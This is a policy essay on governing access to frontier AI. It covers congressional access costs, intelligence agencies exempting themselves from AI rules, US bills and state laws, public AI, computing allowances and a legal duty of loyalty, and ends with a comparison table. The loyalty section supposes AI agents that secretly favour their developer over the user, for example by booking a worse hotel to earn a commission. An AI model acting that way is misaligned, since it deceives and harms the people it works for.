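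If each of the 535 members of Congress had one employee who used AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in August, it would cost about $80 million a year. That is roughly 1% of what Congress spends on the legislative branch. But if every office had a model that can write exploits, attackers would have 535 places to steal access from. It would be safer to give every office the ordinary public model and let one technical office, serving both parties, use the unrestricted one.

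#### Will states exempt themselves?

Lawmakers have usually exempted the agencies that most need watching from AI rules, as the EU did in its AI Act. American federal agencies have to publish lists of how they use AI, but intelligence agencies and the Defense Department don't. So a law that requires agencies to log their use of AI and bans some uses might cover the pensions department but not an intelligence agency that can read people's private messages.

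A partial answer is to forbid developers to sell frontier models to any agency that won't let inspectors see its logs. A legislature could also refuse to fund such an agency. But a government could avoid the sales ban by training its own model, and it could ignore the threat to funding if it had a loyal majority in the legislature. The objection is therefore largely right about intelligence agencies.

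Equal access is more robust because it doesn't require an agency to report on itself, but the executive could still obstruct it. If, as The Next Web reported, the White House can decide which companies get new models, it might be able to delay access for a parliament's experts too. Courts and legislatures would need a legal right to the models as well as the money to buy them.

### What legislatures have proposed

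In August, Tech Policy Press described two bills before the US Congress. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. Its threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, ten times the EU's. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.

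Both would give Congress more information about developers, and an audit could find safeguards that attackers can bypass. Tech Policy Press describes no provision in either that would let a refused researcher appeal or make an intelligence agency keep logs.

American states have gone further in passing laws, though these mostly cover developers. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, the same year. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi (2026) says that how California implements its law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. But a state can't easily inspect a federal intelligence agency, so only Congress can make the rules for such agencies, and those are the hardest to pass.

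### Helping people get strong AI

Giving more people good AI is meant to reduce their dependence on a few companies and narrow the gap that money creates, but it does little to prevent misuse by individuals.

**Publicly funded AI** would be a model that a government develops for everyone. In their 2023 essay *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that the United States should fund and direct such models, though it needn't own the chip factories or data centres. In a later essay, *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier compared publicly funded AI to a public option in health care, which private companies would have to match or beat.

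Schneier and Sanders estimated that the computing for one competitive training run cost more than $100 million, and frontier models have become much more expensive since. Switzerland has tried public AI on a smaller scale. In 2025 its public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model with up to 70 billion parameters, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3. California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, but building the cluster requires separate funding.

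A public model would reduce companies' power by giving more of it to the state. A government that could shut down Fable by letter could probably switch off its own model more easily, and it might also hold records of people's conversations with the model. An independent agency could run the model and publish the weights so that others could host copies. Publishing them would be reasonably safe if the model were no better at dangerous tasks than models already available to download, but this limit would usually keep the public model some months behind the best ones.

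**A guaranteed computing allowance** would let people use the companies' models instead. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) proposes that Congress give every American a monthly AI allowance to use with any certified provider. A charge on large frontier developers or a fund that already subsidises broadband could pay for it. Sam Altman has suggested giving each person a share of a future OpenAI model, but Frazier objects that this would leave one company in control.

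Frazier gives no total cost, but an allowance of $20 a month for about 265 million adults would cost roughly $64 billion a year. The broadband fund spends about $8 billion a year, which would provide only $2.50 a month per adult even if nothing was left for broadband. The cost would fall if many people never used their allowance. Fewer than 3% of American households pay for AI, though it's unclear how many would use more if it were free.

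An allowance of $20 wouldn't cover heavy use, but a small amount can be valuable for the right task. Frazier cites research in which law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time. Such answers could help a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, and it makes more sense to give an allowance to people in that position than to everyone. Estonia has targeted older school pupils with AI Leap, a programme to give them free AI tools. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company is also offering $1 billion in credits to people and organisations that defend computer systems, although it decides who gets them.

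An allowance also sends public money to the companies whose power it is supposed to offset. Schneier and Sanders rejected a similar plan, in which the government would buy or license private models, because the public still couldn't see how the models worked or control them.

**A legal duty of loyalty** would address part of that problem. Schneier and Sanders imagined AI as a butler who hears everything and secretly works for the company that supplied it. The duty would bar the provider of a personal agent from putting its own interests ahead of the user's. For example, an agent booking a hotel couldn't choose a worse one to earn the developer a commission.

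Lawyers and many financial advisers already owe their clients such a duty. In 2018 American senators proposed a similar one for online companies that hold personal data, but Congress didn't pass it. AI companies would lose commissions and face more lawsuits, and some would raise subscription prices to compensate.

Loyalty would be hard to prove. The people in Anthropic's bargaining experiment barely noticed when a weaker agent got them a worse deal, so they probably wouldn't notice a disloyal one. A regulator could test for disloyalty by giving the same task to hundreds of agents and checking whether their choices favoured their developer. Loyalty would also need limits, because an agent that did whatever its user wanted would help an attacker. A lawyer may not help a client commit a crime, and the law could hold agents' providers to the same standard.

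None of these three measures would get the pump researcher access to the restricted model. The researcher can afford the subscription, and even a loyal agent couldn't write an exploit that its filters block. They most need a rule that a lone researcher's record counts as proof, and somebody to enforce it when the developer refuses access.

### Comparing the rules

The costs in dollars are rough calculations, except the one for public AI, which is Schneier and Sanders' 2023 figure.

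| Rule | Does it reduce misuse by individuals? | Does it check institutions? | Main cost | Who has tried it or something similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block only dangerous abilities | Yes | A little, since critics keep strong AI for other work | Honest requests that filters stop | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Let individuals qualify on published criteria | Keeps most of the benefit of vetting | Some, since outsiders can report what institutions hide | Identity records that others could misuse | Anthropic, at its lowest level |
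| Reasons, appeals and expiry dates | No | Yes, against arbitrary refusals | $3 million for 10,000 appeals | Anthropic allows new applications but describes no appeal |
| Independent evaluation | Yes, by finding bypasses | Yes for developers, less for agencies | Skilled staff and a risk of theft | Anthropic, the UK's AISI |
| Disclosure of internal models | No | Yes for companies | Some paperwork | California |
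| Logs of institutional use | No | Yes, after the event | Inspectors, and secrets to protect | The FBI, for database searches |
| Bans on named uses | No | Only if outsiders can enforce them | Some useful work that agencies give up | The EU, except for national security |
| Equal access for courts, legislatures and opposition parties | No, and accounts could be stolen | Yes | $80 million a year for Congress | Britain funds opposition research |
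| Publicly funded AI | No | Yes for companies, but it may strengthen the state | More than $100 million per training run in 2023 | Switzerland |
| Computing allowance | No | A little | $64 billion a year at $20 a month | Estonia, for school pupils |
| Duty of loyalty | No | Yes for companies that supply agents | Lost commissions and more lawsuits | Lawyers and financial advisers |
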